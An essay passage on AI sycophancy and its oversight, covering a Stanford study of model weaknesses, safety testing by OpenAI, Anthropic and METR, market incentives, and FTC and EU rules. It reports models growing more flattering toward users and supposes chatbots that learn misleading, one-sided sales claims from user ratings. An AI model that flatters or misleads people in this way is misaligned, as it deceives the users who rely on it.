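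Progress across the industry is less clear. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

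OpenAI has made some of its tests more realistic. For an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models, it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most conversations use, and tested abilities at the highest. In October 2025, it had added a test for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Language models grade that test, so the grading could have the same weaknesses as other automated judging.

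A published score doesn't show what score would have stopped the launch. The formal risk assessments in these cards concentrate on more catastrophic dangers, so a model could pass them all and still tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses help with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to automate AI research, and catastrophic harm from misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists biological, cyber and self-improvement threats as the subjects of OpenAI's equivalent assessment.

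A developer can also respond to a poor result by fixing the problem instead of rejecting the model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this, and with some problems in child safety, by changing the standing instructions on its website, claude.ai. This may be a sensible response, but other companies that build products on the same models don't automatically get those instructions.

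Outside reviewers are more independent, but so far they have often looked at other risks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement that covered the model's ability to do AI research. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Under a similar arrangement for sycophancy, reviewers could check the facts in real conversations, but they would still need the power to delay a launch.

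### Competition and legal duties

A company that blocks a popular version may lose users to a rival that doesn't, just as either seller in the earlier example would have lost six points of market share if it alone had stopped exaggerating. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage if companies expect it to be enforced. If six points of market share are worth $6 million and regulators catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $60 million to make exaggeration unprofitable.

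In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent to mislead, so a business can't excuse a false sales claim by saying its chatbot learned it from customers' ratings. The law is much less useful against misleading headlines and political posts, because the Constitution strongly protects speech that isn't advertising.

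The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive goes further and prohibits businesses from presenting information in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase, even if the information is factually correct. A chatbot that sells a phone by mentioning only its strengths could break this rule without saying anything false.

For feeds, the EU's Digital Services Act requires something close to the independent checks described above. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks from their services every year, including the effects of their ranking systems on elections and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. The Act doesn't limit the share of misleading posts, so a platform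 can comply while its ranking still favours some of them.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of distorting people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. But because of the word "purposefully", a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a habit its chatbot picked up from users' ratings.
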